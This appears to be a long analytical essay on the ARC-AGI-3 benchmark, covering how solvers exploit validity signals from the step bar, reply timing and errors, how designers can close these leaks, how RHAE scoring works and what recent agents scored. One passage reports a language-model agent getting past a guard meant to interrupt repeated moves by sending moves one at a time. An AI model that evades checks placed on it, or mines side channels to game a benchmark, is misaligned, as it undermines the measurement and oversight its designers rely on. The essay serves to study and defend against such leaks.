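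The Ladder also limits how much an entrant can learn over a whole competition. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.01, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. Their proof assumes that the loss has an upper limit. Log loss can be arbitrarily large for a confident wrong answer, so an organiser would have to cap it first.

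The defence also hides small improvements from honest entrants. In the example with 55 games, a margin of half a percentage point would hide the completion of a single first level. An entrant would have to complete six more first levels at human efficiency before the leaderboard changed.

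## Making feedback the same for valid and invalid actions

The Ladder withholds small score changes from the people who submit solvers. A designer can do something similar within a game by making the bar, the delay and the error codes the same whether or not an action was valid.

In computer security, this property is called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. One can test this by deleting the first group's commands from the record and running the rest again. The second group should get exactly the same output.

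In a benchmark, strict noninterference would mean that the hidden facts, such as which cells respond to a click, what a switch does and what completes a level, have no effect on what the solver sees. The solver could then never learn the rules, so a benchmark needs an exception for effects that belong to the game, such as a door opening. The rest of the feedback should depend only on what the solver already knows, such as how many actions it has taken.

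Let V be 1 if an action was valid and 0 if it wasn't, let B be what the board has shown so far, including the result of the action, and let U be the rest of the reply. The designer wants

I(V; U | B) = 0

The left side is the average number of bits that U adds about V once the solver has seen B. A solver may still learn from the board that an action was valid, but it should learn nothing more from the bar or the clock. Suppose one in ten actions that leave the board unchanged is a press with a hidden effect. A bar that moves only for those presses adds an average of 0.47 bits each time the board stays the same, while one that loses a step after every input adds nothing, because the solver could have predicted it.

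### Which failed actions now cost a step

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Smit said that the bar in the redesigned games also moves after a valid action that doesn't really change anything. This seems to cover a key press against a wall, if the game accepts the key. It leaves open what happens after a click on empty background, which the game may reject. The redesigned bar could work in either of two ways:

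| Action | Preview bar, by Smit's account | New bar, if every input costs a step | New bar, if only accepted inputs cost a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press that moves the player | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Accepted key press into a wall | Stays still | Moves | Moves |
| Rejected click on background | Stays still | Moves | Stays still |

The difference matters a great deal in click games. If rejected clicks still leave the bar unchanged, a program that compares whole frames can learn to avoid the background, as StochasticGoose did in the preview. The bar would even be a more exact signal of validity than before, because it would now distinguish accepted actions from rejected ones.

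The game engine leaves this choice to each game's designer. According to ARC Prize's *ARCEngine* documentation, the function that moves an object leaves it in place if something blocks it and returns a list of what it hit. The game's own code then determines what happens next, including whether a step is deducted. A click can also miss by landing on the background or on the border around the playing area. The border appears because the engine enlarges a small playing area by a whole-number factor and fills the rest of the frame. A 24 by 24 area becomes 48 by 48, so 1,792 of the frame's 4,096 cells are border. A designer could easily deduct a step for a click on the background and forget to do so for a click on the border.

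The evidence is mixed on whether invalid actions use a step in the current games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes an agent that tests a suspected step counter by taking any action and seeing if the counter shrinks by one unit, which assumes that every input uses a step. But the agent also abandons a planned path when it repeats a move into an obstacle "without altering a single pixel". Taken literally, this could never happen if every blocked move changed the step bar, though the check may ignore the bar.

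The rerun of StochasticGoose by Onoda and colleagues is also hard to interpret. If the bar moves after every input, the agent has nothing to learn unless it masks the bar, yet it completed the first level about twice as often as random play. Some bars may still not move after some failed actions. Or the agent may have gained only from choosing a type of action before choosing a cell, which would help in the nine of the 20 games that mix keys and clicks.

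The rule probably differs between games. The code for the 25 public games is available, so anyone can check the rule in a particular game, but the answer applies only to that version. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games, including vc33, on a single day in April, but does not describe the changes.

A designer who wants the same rule in every game could deduct steps in the engine. Every game has to call one particular function when it finishes handling an action, whatever the action did. Deducting a step in that function would count hits, misses and bumps alike, without each game having to implement the deduction. The engine would need exceptions for resets and perhaps for undo.

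### How solvers get around a bar that always moves

If every input moves the timing bar, a solver can no longer tell valid actions from invalid ones by comparing whole frames, and each wrong guess uses up a step, which brings the restart closer. The second effect is harder to avoid because the solver can leave the bar out of its comparison but can't recover a used step.

Ignoring the bar takes very little work. Rudakov and colleagues detected probable status bars and masked them in the preview. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* uses a simpler rule, treating any change within three cells of the edge as part of the display. In a record of 9,913 actions, it found 2,331 that led back to a board it had already seen in the same attempt. Comparing whole frames would have missed nearly all of these repeats if the bar was lower each time.

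A solver may not have to find the bar. In one turn of ls20 from the same agent's records, a key press moved the player one tile, changing 50 cells on the board and two in the display. If a bump changes only the two display cells, a program can separate moves from bumps by counting the changed cells. It could learn a suitable threshold from a few dozen actions.

A bar that is completely independent of validity is also easier to subtract. Suppose a solver clicks a cell it knows is dead, resets the level, and clicks a different cell from the same starting position. The bar is equally long both times, so any difference between the two resulting frames must come from the board. The solver can again compare whole frames without a mask, but it has to reset the level and make any moves needed to return to the same position.

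Masking the display can hide information the solver needs if the display contains more than a counter. In ls20, the display includes an icon that the player has to match with the shape in the goal. A solver that masks the icon along with the bar will treat states that differ only in the icon as the same. The developer of the three-cell rule tested a guard that would interrupt the agent whenever the board repeated, and found that it would have stopped six moves that completed a level.

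The guard had little effect in live play. The agent completed 52 of 97 levels with it on and 50 with it off. The language model bypassed the guard by sending moves separately, and the share of calls with just one action rose from 8.9% to 17.8%.

A designer could make masking harder by spreading the counter across the whole picture, for example by changing the background colour after every action. This seems a bad trade, because people would find it distracting and a program could still compare the two frames from the same step.

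So the redesign stops the crudest version of the attack, which worked without any knowledge of the bar. It leaves changes on the board visible, as it should, because players learn the game from them.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

A constantly changing bar can distract solvers that look for novelty. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues studied a related problem, known as the "noisy TV" problem, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They rewarded agents for reaching situations that the agents could not predict, then put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The pictures never became predictable, so the agent could keep earning rewards by changing the channel, and it took much longer to learn to get through the maze.

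A step counter isn't a noisy TV in the strict sense, because it is easy to predict. In one example from Onoda and colleagues, their world model predicts the steps bar almost perfectly but gets part of a piece's rotation wrong. An agent that seeks out its own prediction errors should soon stop focusing on the bar.

The risk is greater for an agent that treats any frame it hasn't seen as a discovery. A maze with 30 open squares and a 100-step bar can produce about 3,000 different frames. The agent could walk back and forth between two squares until the level restarted, and every frame would count as new. Masking the bar reduces the 3,000 frames to 30.

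Making the bar move at random would create a real noisy TV, and it would do little to hide which actions are valid. If the bar moved after every valid action and after a random half of the invalid ones, a solver that repeated each action five times would see it move every time for only 1 in 32 invalid actions. People would also no longer know how many steps they had left. Random movement is useful for testing whether a solver depends on the bar, but not as a permanent feature of a game.

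### The bar as a false goal

Language-model agents often mistake emptying the bar for the goal. The Tufa Labs team said on Machine Learning Street Talk that the agents also settle on other poor guesses, such as that the goal is to step ten times in some region. Once an agent has tried a couple of wrong hypotheses, the team finds it very hard to get the agent out of the loop.

An agent that doesn't know what the bar is can easily mistake emptying it for the goal. Every action shortens the bar, and something does happen when it runs out, but what happens is that the level restarts. The mistake is hard to disprove before then, because the bar keeps shrinking while the agent tests other ideas.

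A bar that moves after every input probably makes this worse, because even a useless action then looks like progress. But the team reported a general observation and didn't compare the old bar with the new one, so the size of the effect is unknown. The team says people rarely make this mistake. Many of them will have seen energy bars in other games, which is the kind of outside knowledge the designers tried to keep out of the benchmark.

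Some developers explain the bar to the agent. The prompt in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) states that each move uses up a limited step budget. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gets a less definite hint. Frame-analysis software labels a long bar at the edge as probably "moves left" and suggests an action to check this. Such labels need checking because, on held-out games, the software correctly guessed what objects were for about half the time or less.

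The designers could remove the bar from the picture for everyone and put the number of remaining steps in a separate field of the reply. An agent would then be much less likely to mistake the counter for part of the puzzle. However, a failed action would once again leave the whole frame unchanged, so a program could detect it without masking anything. This would give away very little, since masking is so easy. If every input still used up a step, an agent could not infer validity from the number. A separate field looks like the better design for software, while people could continue to see a bar beside the game.

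### Fixing the reply time

A server can remove most of the difference in reply times by waiting until a set time has passed before it answers. In the earlier example, invalid actions take 20 ms on average and valid ones 22 ms, with 10 ms of noise. If all of that noise comes from the server and the times are normally distributed, a server that always waits until 50 ms have passed will be late for about 1 in 390 valid actions and 1 in 740 invalid ones.

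A solver could still compare how often replies are late, but it would need roughly 14,000 repeats of one action, up from 271. At ten replies a second, this would take 24 minutes instead of 27 seconds. With a wait of 80 ms, only a few replies in a billion would be late. Real servers stall more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a designer should measure the slowest replies before choosing the limit.

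Adding a random delay is less effective than the fixed 80 ms limit and slows the game down more. A random delay of between 0 and 346 ms adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 ms, but the average reply times for valid and invalid actions still differ by 2 ms, so a solver can recover the difference with about 27,000 repeats. The random delay lengthens the average reply by 173 ms, compared with about 60 ms for the fixed limit, which leaves almost no difference to measure.

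A single fixed reply time is difficult to use because some actions are legitimately slow. ARC Prize's engine allows one action to produce up to 1,000 frames of animation, which takes half a second at 2,000 frames a second. If every reply took half a second, the 96,000 actions allowed in a preview game would take more than 13 hours, well over the competition's eight-hour limit.

*A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) proposes a compromise in which each reply time is rounded up to one of a few values. A game could answer after 5 ms when it returns one frame and after 500 ms when it returns an animation. The reply already shows the number of frames, so a player learns nothing new from the longer delay. If all 96,000 replies were single frames, they would take eight minutes.

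Rounding helps only if valid and invalid actions that look the same on the screen are also rounded to the same time. If the server rounded times to either 21 or 40 ms, valid actions would be rounded to 40 ms more often, so timing would still help distinguish them from invalid ones. Köpf and Dürmuth also relied on disguising each input before the computer processed it, which limits what an attacker can learn from chosen inputs. A game can't disguise actions this way because the solver must be able to choose its actions.

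Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels*, addressed the case where reply times aren't known in advance. Their system releases replies on a schedule and slows it whenever a reply isn't ready in time. In a simple version, the wait would start at 5 ms and double after each miss, so it would pass half a second after seven misses, however many actions followed.

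From the delays, a solver can learn only which actions caused those misses. There are about 2¹⁰⁴ ways to place seven misses among 96,000 actions, so the delays reveal at most about 104 bits over the entire game. If every reply could be either early or late, the limit would be 96,000 bits. However, one long animation would make every later reply slow as well. If the game's designer knows how long the animations last, a few fixed reply times would work better.

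None of these methods hides everything when the game and the solver run on the same machine. A program might still be able to measure how long the processor was busy before the server began to wait. The benchmark would have to run the game on a separate machine to prevent this.

### Errors, animations and undo

Error replies are easier to fix. A server can return an error for a request that breaks a published rule, such as a click at coordinate 70 when ARC Prize documents a range of 0 to 63. The solver learns nothing new from such an error, and developers need it to find mistakes in their code. For a click on a cell that does nothing, the server should return an ordinary frame with the same fields as after a successful click, as ARC Prize's sample game does.

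Giving every reply the same number of frames would require much more text and storage. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* tested and rejected a text format that uses about 3,500 tokens per frame, tokens being the units in which a language model reads text. If a game filled out every reply to ten frames, each action would need 35,000 tokens in this format, and four actions would exceed the 118,000 at which that agent starts deleting its history. After the preview, ARC Prize reported that some recordings of brute-force play had grown to tens of gigabytes, even without added frames.

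Players are meant to see real animations, so there is little reason to hide them. The designer only has to ensure that an accepted action with nothing to animate returns one frame, as a rejected action does. Sending only the last frame after every action would make the number of frames constant, but solvers would miss any motion that ends where it began, such as a ball that rolls away and comes back.

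A game can stop undo from revealing validity by saving its state before every input, including the ones it rejects. This is slightly annoying for people, because someone who pushes a block the wrong way and then clicks on empty background must press undo twice to get the block back.

### What players need to know

ARC Prize decided to list the available actions after the preview and promised to point out when clicking on the grid was allowed. A person who doesn't know that clicking is possible hasn't failed at reasoning about the puzzle. Listing the actions is consistent with changing the bar to hide which actions are valid, because the list gives the controls, while the preview bar also revealed whether a particular use of a control had worked.

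In the language of noninterference, the designers can declare the list of controls public. They have to be more careful if the list changes during play, which ARC Prize's *list actions* documentation allows. A key that is listed only when the player is beside a certain object reveals something about that object. If the designers want players to discover this for themselves, they should keep the key on the list throughout the game. If they want players to know, they could also make the object light up, so that people looking at the board don't miss it.

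People also need to know that the game received their input. Someone who presses a key and sees no change can't tell whether the key did nothing or the connection failed. A bar that moves after every input confirms that the input arrived without revealing whether it was valid. In this respect the redesign is better for people than the preview bar, though they now lose steps when they misclick.

The hardest case is a switch that opens a door only on the third press. Once the bar moves after every input, a person has no more reason to press the switch again than to press the wall. A designer who wants people to find the switch should add a visible effect, such as a small light that comes on with each press. A program that watches for changes will also notice the light but will still have to work out what the switch is for.

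## Charging for every action

A designer can leave a validity signal in place and still penalize solvers for collecting it, as the full version of ARC-AGI-3 does through its scoring. Each action a solver takes to find out what works lowers its score for the level, regardless of the timing bar. Restarting the level restores the steps on the bar, but the earlier actions still count against the score.

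### How RHAE works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the full formula for Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). A completed level earns the squared ratio of human to solver actions, up to a limit of 1.15:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the number of actions that a typical successful person took, a is the number the solver took, and S is the score for the level. An unfinished level scores zero. If h is 10, a solver that takes 20 actions gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes the solver's action count as cumulative, so actions before a reset should still count. Otherwise a solver could explore without penalty, reset the level and enter a perfect solution.

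Later levels carry more weight. If a game has n levels and the solver completes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the tutorial level is worth 4.8% of the game's score and the last level 28.6%. A solver that completes only the first five levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%, however quickly it plays. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

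*ARC-AGI-3* explains that without the square, a solver that took twice as many actions as a person would keep half the credit, which the Foundation considered too generous. The formula adapts a measure from robot navigation that gives credit for arriving and deducts some for detours.

Sources disagree about whether the limit of 1.15 applies before or after squaring. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or 132%. But the text beside the formula gives a maximum of 115%, and the current methodology page gives "at most 1.15". *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, and *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrowed the metric, both apply the limit after squaring. This is almost certainly right, and it means that a solver reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, rather than 13%. The difference doesn't matter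 for brute force, because it affects only levels that a solver completes in fewer actions than people need.

### The human baseline and the cut-off

The baseline comes from paid members of the public, about ten per game, each playing it for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the action counts of the people who completed it and uses the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if an even number of people completed it.

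Until 14 April 2026, ARC-AGI-3 used the second-best person's action count as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this was changed because the standard could depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach. One lucky person could therefore set a standard that good reasoning couldn't meet.

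On the same day, ARC Prize raised the limit on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could still score 100% overall. It put the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the middle person took 15, the score on that level for a solver that took 30 would rise from 11% to 25%.

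The Foundation also stops a run when it reaches five times the human action count for a level. It introduced this cut-off because testing a frontier model on the whole benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes more actions than that would earn less than 4% anyway.

That is true of the level itself but not of the levels after it. A solver might take six times as many actions as a person to finish the tutorial, then play the other five levels as efficiently as a person. It would score 95% on the game without the cut-off, but zero if the cut-off ended the game during the tutorial. Such slow starters may be rare, but they are the solvers that learn from exploring.

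### Does a click that does nothing count?

If failed actions don't count, probing is still free and the scoring does nothing to discourage it.

The methodology page is unclear about whether no-ops count as actions. It defines an action as a command, move or input that "affects the game state". Read literally, this excludes no-ops, and The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted it that way when the benchmark came out. But the page contrasts actions with tool calls, reasoning steps and retries, which happen inside the solver. The phrase may only be meant to distinguish inputs sent to the game from the solver's internal steps.

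Most of the other evidence suggests that no-ops count. In its review of the preview, ARC Prize described StochasticGoose's clicks without results as moves the agent had used. In ARC Prize's sample click game, a miss completes the turn just as a hit does. In March 2026, ARC Prize also fixed a bug involving scoring updates after a command arrived when the game was already over, which suggests that the scorer counts commands as they come in. If a game deducts a step for every input, even a useless click changes the step counter, so the click would arguably meet the literal definition too.

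No-ops therefore very probably count, but ARC Prize should state this, as *Witness* does for failed attempts and resets. Anyone with the toolkit could check by clicking an empty cell ten times and looking at the scorecard total.

### What 350 wasted clicks cost

Suppose people need 5 actions for a level, and a solver makes 350 useless clicks before it enters a perfect five-click solution. Its score is

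(5/355)² ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

An official run would be cut off after 25 actions, before reaching that point. If about a dozen cells in the frame respond to clicks, as the preview replay of vc33 suggested, a solver that clicks at random has a 7% chance of hitting at least one of them in 25 clicks.

The preview's score used the same ratio without squaring it. The table applies both rules to the same level. The rows for 9 and 24 actions show the median and slowest of five runs that Rudakov and colleagues' program made on the first level of vc33, where the true baseline is slightly below 5.

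| Actions taken | Preview score | RHAE level score | Within the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 6 | 83% | 69% | Yes |
| 9 | 56% | 31% | Yes |
| 24 | 21% | 4% | Yes |
| 355 | 1.4% | 0.02% | No |

Charging for actions therefore stops blind clicking but not a program like this one, which tries distinct shapes first. Charging protects later levels much better. The same program needed about 69,000 actions to complete the sixth level of vc33 in the preview. People need about 50 for the sixth level in the full benchmark, so the cut-off would stop the program after 250.

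A wasted click lowers a level's score much more when the level is short, by 31 percentage points when the baseline is 5 and only 4 when it is 50. The level weights roughly cancel out this difference in the game score. vc33 now has seven levels, so one wasted click lowers its game score by about 1.1 points on the first level and about 0.8 on the sixth.

The new rules would have changed the preview results considerably. StochasticGoose earned an average of 17% of the credit on each level it completed. If it was equally inefficient on every level, squaring would have cut its overall score from 12.58% to about 2%, although uneven play would have left it with more. Tomas Engine, which completed one level about as efficiently as a person, would have kept its 3.70% and moved ahead. Weighting the levels would then have dropped Tomas Engine to 0.7% and put StochasticGoose back in front, because a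 first level is worth only 1/45 of a nine-level game. Together, the two rules lower the scores of solvers that search their way through many levels or complete only the tutorials.

### Scores since the launch

There are three kinds of ARC-AGI-3 score, and they aren't comparable. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games. Kaggle competition entrants run their agents offline on hidden games. Anyone can also report a score on the 25 public games. These scores usually involve a harness, software that passes frames and actions between a game and a model and may add memory or tools.

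At launch in March 2026, the four models in *ARC-AGI-3* scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on the semi-private games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score had reached 7.78% by July. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in September. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table also includes the December results that ARC Prize released with the final competition standings.

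| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A solver that needed trial and error on each screen would be very unlikely to do that.

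In the Kaggle competition, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. These agents had far less computing power than the commercial models. Frieder describes having nine hours on one graphics card without internet access, which meant compressing a model with 176 billion parameters to fit. Frieder's score of 75.56 is slightly above the winning score, but it comes from Kaggle's public leaderboard, not the final ranking. Agents on that leaderboard play hidden games, so it isn't a score on the 25 public games either.

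ARC Prize's *Competition Mode* bases a solver's efficiency score on every available game, including any it doesn't open, so the solver can't raise its average by skipping the hard ones.

On the public games, harnesses produced high scores much sooner. Symbolica (2026) reported 36.08% on launch day with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 0.2% without the company's software. By late July, three entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 99% or more.

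The public games are easier than the private ones, and the Foundation found that harnesses could transfer very unevenly even among the public games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

### The Duck and Reki

Charging for actions makes it more important to learn as much as possible from each validity signal, though the signals are still useful. The first two prizewinners in the June 2026 round of the Kaggle competition did this in different ways.

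The Duck is Tufa Labs' successor to StochasticGoose. According to ARC Prize, it runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, inside a live Python session. The harness turns the game state into Python variables, and the model reasons, runs code, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. It can view the board as an image or a grid of characters, or zoom in on a region with a segmentation tool. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages, so the agent can keep playing indefinitely but loses whatever it hasn't seen recently.

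The Duck doesn't need a built-in detector for changed frames, because two frames are stored as variables and the model can write a detector in one line of code. It can leave out the timing bar if it has worked out what the bar is, and ignore the result if it isn't useful. StochasticGoose could only use this signal to click more often on things that looked like past successes, while The Duck can investigate why a click failed. Tufa Labs found that adding hand-made tools hurt performance, and credited its gains to images and better base models.

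Reki, the runner-up, kept the signal as a fixed rule. On each turn it sends recent frames to Gemma-4-31B, a model that can read images, and prompts it for what has changed, a plan and the next one to four actions. Separate code chooses where to click when the agent is exploring or the model offers nothing usable. It gives priority to small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. If clicking on a certain type of object never changes anything, a rule called "dead-signature" detects this and the agent stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level.

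Suppose a level has eight decorative shapes that look alike, and people need ten actions to complete it. An agent that tries all eight shapes and then completes the level in ten more actions scores (10/18)², or 31%. An agent that stops testing the shapes after two failures scores (10/12)², or 69%. The preview ranked agents by levels completed, so the six extra clicks would have mattered only in a tie.

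The rule generalises from one shape to others of the same kind, much as StochasticGoose's network did, but it needs no training. If a switch does nothing until the player has moved a block, however, an early test could lead the agent to ignore every switch in the level. This risk is smaller for Reki than it was for StochasticGoose, because Reki's language model can still propose a click for a reason. Entrants can turn the rule off with a single setting, so its value would be easy to measure, but ARC Prize's announcement gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of Reki's score came from the rule and how much from the model.

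The third-placed agent, forge, also suggests that extra components were not the main source of success. It could generate several candidate actions and have an arbiter choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. Its author also found that tests on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

### What raises scores now

Memory accounts for some of the largest measured gains. In the December results, preserving the model's reasoning added 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this argument in July. In the public game cd82, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the settings turned on. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining its low scores this way, but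 ARC Prize's own tests of later models support the explanation.

A model that forgets what it has learned has to repeat experiments, and each repeated action lowers its score. Its low score then reflects forgetting as much as poor reasoning, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Solvers also gain by moving the search out of the game. RHAE counts actions but not thinking, so a solver can try out plans in its own copy of the game without lowering its score. In Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, a model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and plans inside it. Retrodict, an entry on the community leaderboard, logs every frame and acts on a new idea about the rules only if it reproduces the recorded history. A click that did nothing can then help test every later hypothesis, which makes it much more useful than if the solver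 only added the cell to a list of dead ones.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* attaches a prediction to each batch of actions, so each batch is also an experiment. It uses a single agent with 50 lines of instructions, whereas an earlier system from the same group used six specialised agents with 1,821 lines of prompts.

*Memento 3* (2026) reports that its agent scored 100 on all 25 public games with a total of 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The agent couldn't see the games' source code.

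Some public scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Schema's 99% comes from running one model, using a stronger one to rerun any game that scored below 80, and keeping the higher score. Each person in the baseline study had only one attempt at each game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes another agent of this type, acknowledges that only the private games can show whether the agent's tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

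*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, whose title attributes its performance to perception rather than planning, scored 16.53 on the hidden Kaggle games. Frieder's system scored much higher and led to a different conclusion, that no single component explains the result. Frieder's agents have no learned exploration policy, the component that won the preview.

None of these results isolates the effect of charging for actions, because the models improved enormously over the same months and the designers also changed the games. The clearest evidence that the charge works is still Onoda and colleagues' rerun of StochasticGoose, which completed more levels than random play but got no higher RHAE.

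Fewer actions can also save money. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness for about $26,000. At medium effort it scored 38.6% but cost more, about $48,000, because it took more actions and each one required another call to the model.

### Does the score hide how much a solver can finish?

The most common complaint about RHAE is that it conflates whether a solver can complete a game with how quickly it does so. In *momom2's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, momom2 accused the Foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high scores for people and penalizes anything below human level. In practice, momom2 argued, the metric is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a solver matches the best human.

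This description of the formula goes too far. A solver that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Since April, the baseline has also been set by the median successful person rather than the second-best.

The complaint is much stronger as a criticism of the launch publicity, which compared "100%" for people with less than 1% for AI. The 100% means that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete that level. An average person would therefore score well below 100 on the scale used for the models.

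The Foundation replies that it set out to measure efficiency. It defines intelligence by how efficiently a solver learns something new, and counting completed levels would reward brute force. StochasticGoose's win in the preview supports this.

RHAE also gives more information about completion than the critics allow. Let F be the share of the level weights that a solver has unlocked by completing levels, averaged over games. RHAE can't be higher than F because of the ceiling on each game. Because of the cut-off, a solver earns at least 4% of the weight of every level it completes, so F can't be more than 25 times RHAE. A solver that scores 62.7% has therefore completed at least 62.7% of the levels by weight, averaged over games.

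For the best launch model, which scored 0.50%, F was at most 12.5%, assuming that the cut-off applied to its runs. Completing the first two levels of every six-level game would have given 14%. The model's low score therefore can't be explained by it finishing most games inefficiently. Scores from shortened runs can't show whether it would have finished more games without the cut-off.

The metric loses information at the top of the scale, as momom2 also objected. *Memento 3* took fewer than half as many actions as the baseline, but a solver that exactly matched the baseline would also score 100. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside RHAE. Even that comparison slightly favors the agents, because the Foundation paid people an extra $5 for each game they solved and nothing for solving it in fewer moves.

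Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would answer most of the objection. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports both for GPT-5.5, which scored 50.2% on the public games and completed 118 of their 183 levels.

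## Testing a benchmark for leaks

Penalizing actions makes a leak less useful to a player, but a designer still has to find out whether a game has one. The usual first check is to have a program play at random.

### Random play and state graphs

*ARC-AGI-3* describes three random tests for each new game. In the first, a program plays for up to 50,000 steps and should not complete any level. In the second, it plays for 1,000,000 steps and should not complete any level after the tutorial. The third also runs for 1,000,000 steps, but it covers every level and mainly checks for crashes, malformed frames and inconsistent hidden states.

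A long run without a win doesn't prove that the chance of winning is tiny. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts. If random play wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is still a 37% chance that such a run contains no wins.

The Foundation also uses a state graph to estimate a random player's chance of winning. A program starts at the level's opening state, follows the actions one by one, and treats two states as the same only if both the frame and the hidden state match. Let P(s) be the chance of winning from state s. It is 1 if the level is complete and 0 if the game is over. Otherwise, it is the average of P over the states that the possible actions lead to. When the graph is too large to finish, counting every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound, and counting each as a win gives an upper bound. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the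 limit at one random win in 10,000 attempts.

Random play has a 1-in-355 chance of winning the first level of ls20 with three lives, which is far over this limit. The chance per life is about 1 in 1,060 if each life starts the level afresh. The Foundation accepts these odds because the level is a tutorial. Tutorials are presumably exempt from the 50,000-step test too, since ls20 would probably have failed it otherwise. If three lives last about 130 actions, the test allows about 385 attempts, and random play would win at least one of them about two times in three.

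### Why a level can pass and still leak

A random player wastes most of its clicks, and a solver that avoids no-ops does not. Suppose a state has n possible actions, of which k change the state and the rest do nothing and use no steps. Then

P(s) = (1/n) × [(n − k) × P(s) + sum of P over the k new states]

which simplifies to

P(s) = (1/k) × [sum of P over the k new states]

No-ops don't affect the chance of winning an attempt, so the random solver wins as often as the filtering solver, although it needs many more clicks. The test therefore fairly estimates the filtering solver's chance per attempt, as long as no-ops carry no penalty.

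If no-ops use up steps, a random player and a solver that knows the live cells can have very different chances of winning. In the earlier example with four buttons, five presses and a restart after 100 clicks, a random player wins about one attempt in 500,000, well below the test's limit. A solver that knows the live cells wins one in 1,024, about ten times the limit.

It is unclear whether the Foundation's calculation already filters out no-ops. Its program lists "the currently valid actions" in each state, and a random player choosing only from actions that work would avoid no-ops. But the program also records invalid actions, so the list may just be the available controls. A designer can remove the doubt by calculating the chance twice from the same graph, once with all actions and once without no-ops. The second calculation has to ignore the step counter when comparing states, or a no-op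 that uses a step will count as a real change.

The tests by Onoda and colleagues described earlier suggest that the gap is real. Random play never completed a second level in 1,000 actions, but a state-graph explorer with no information about the goal did so in 7% of runs.

### Liew's audit of the public games

Liew's claim that simple strategies can reach all 25 public games comes from a May 2026 audit. By Liew's count, ten games need a single blind action, five need a click after some probing, and eight need one action repeated 50 to 200 times. Of the other two, one needs a repeated key press and one needs varied exploration.

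Liew never defines "solved" or "reachable", but the scores give some indication of what "solved" means. Solving four of the 25 games produced a score of 0.2116, which equals 4 × 1.15²/25, and 1.15² is the most that Liew's formula allows for one game. Each solved game therefore earned the maximum, as if the agent had won the whole game faster than people do. Under the official rules, completing only the first level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21 of that game's score. Four such games would add up to less than 0.8% of the total, compared with Liew's 21%.

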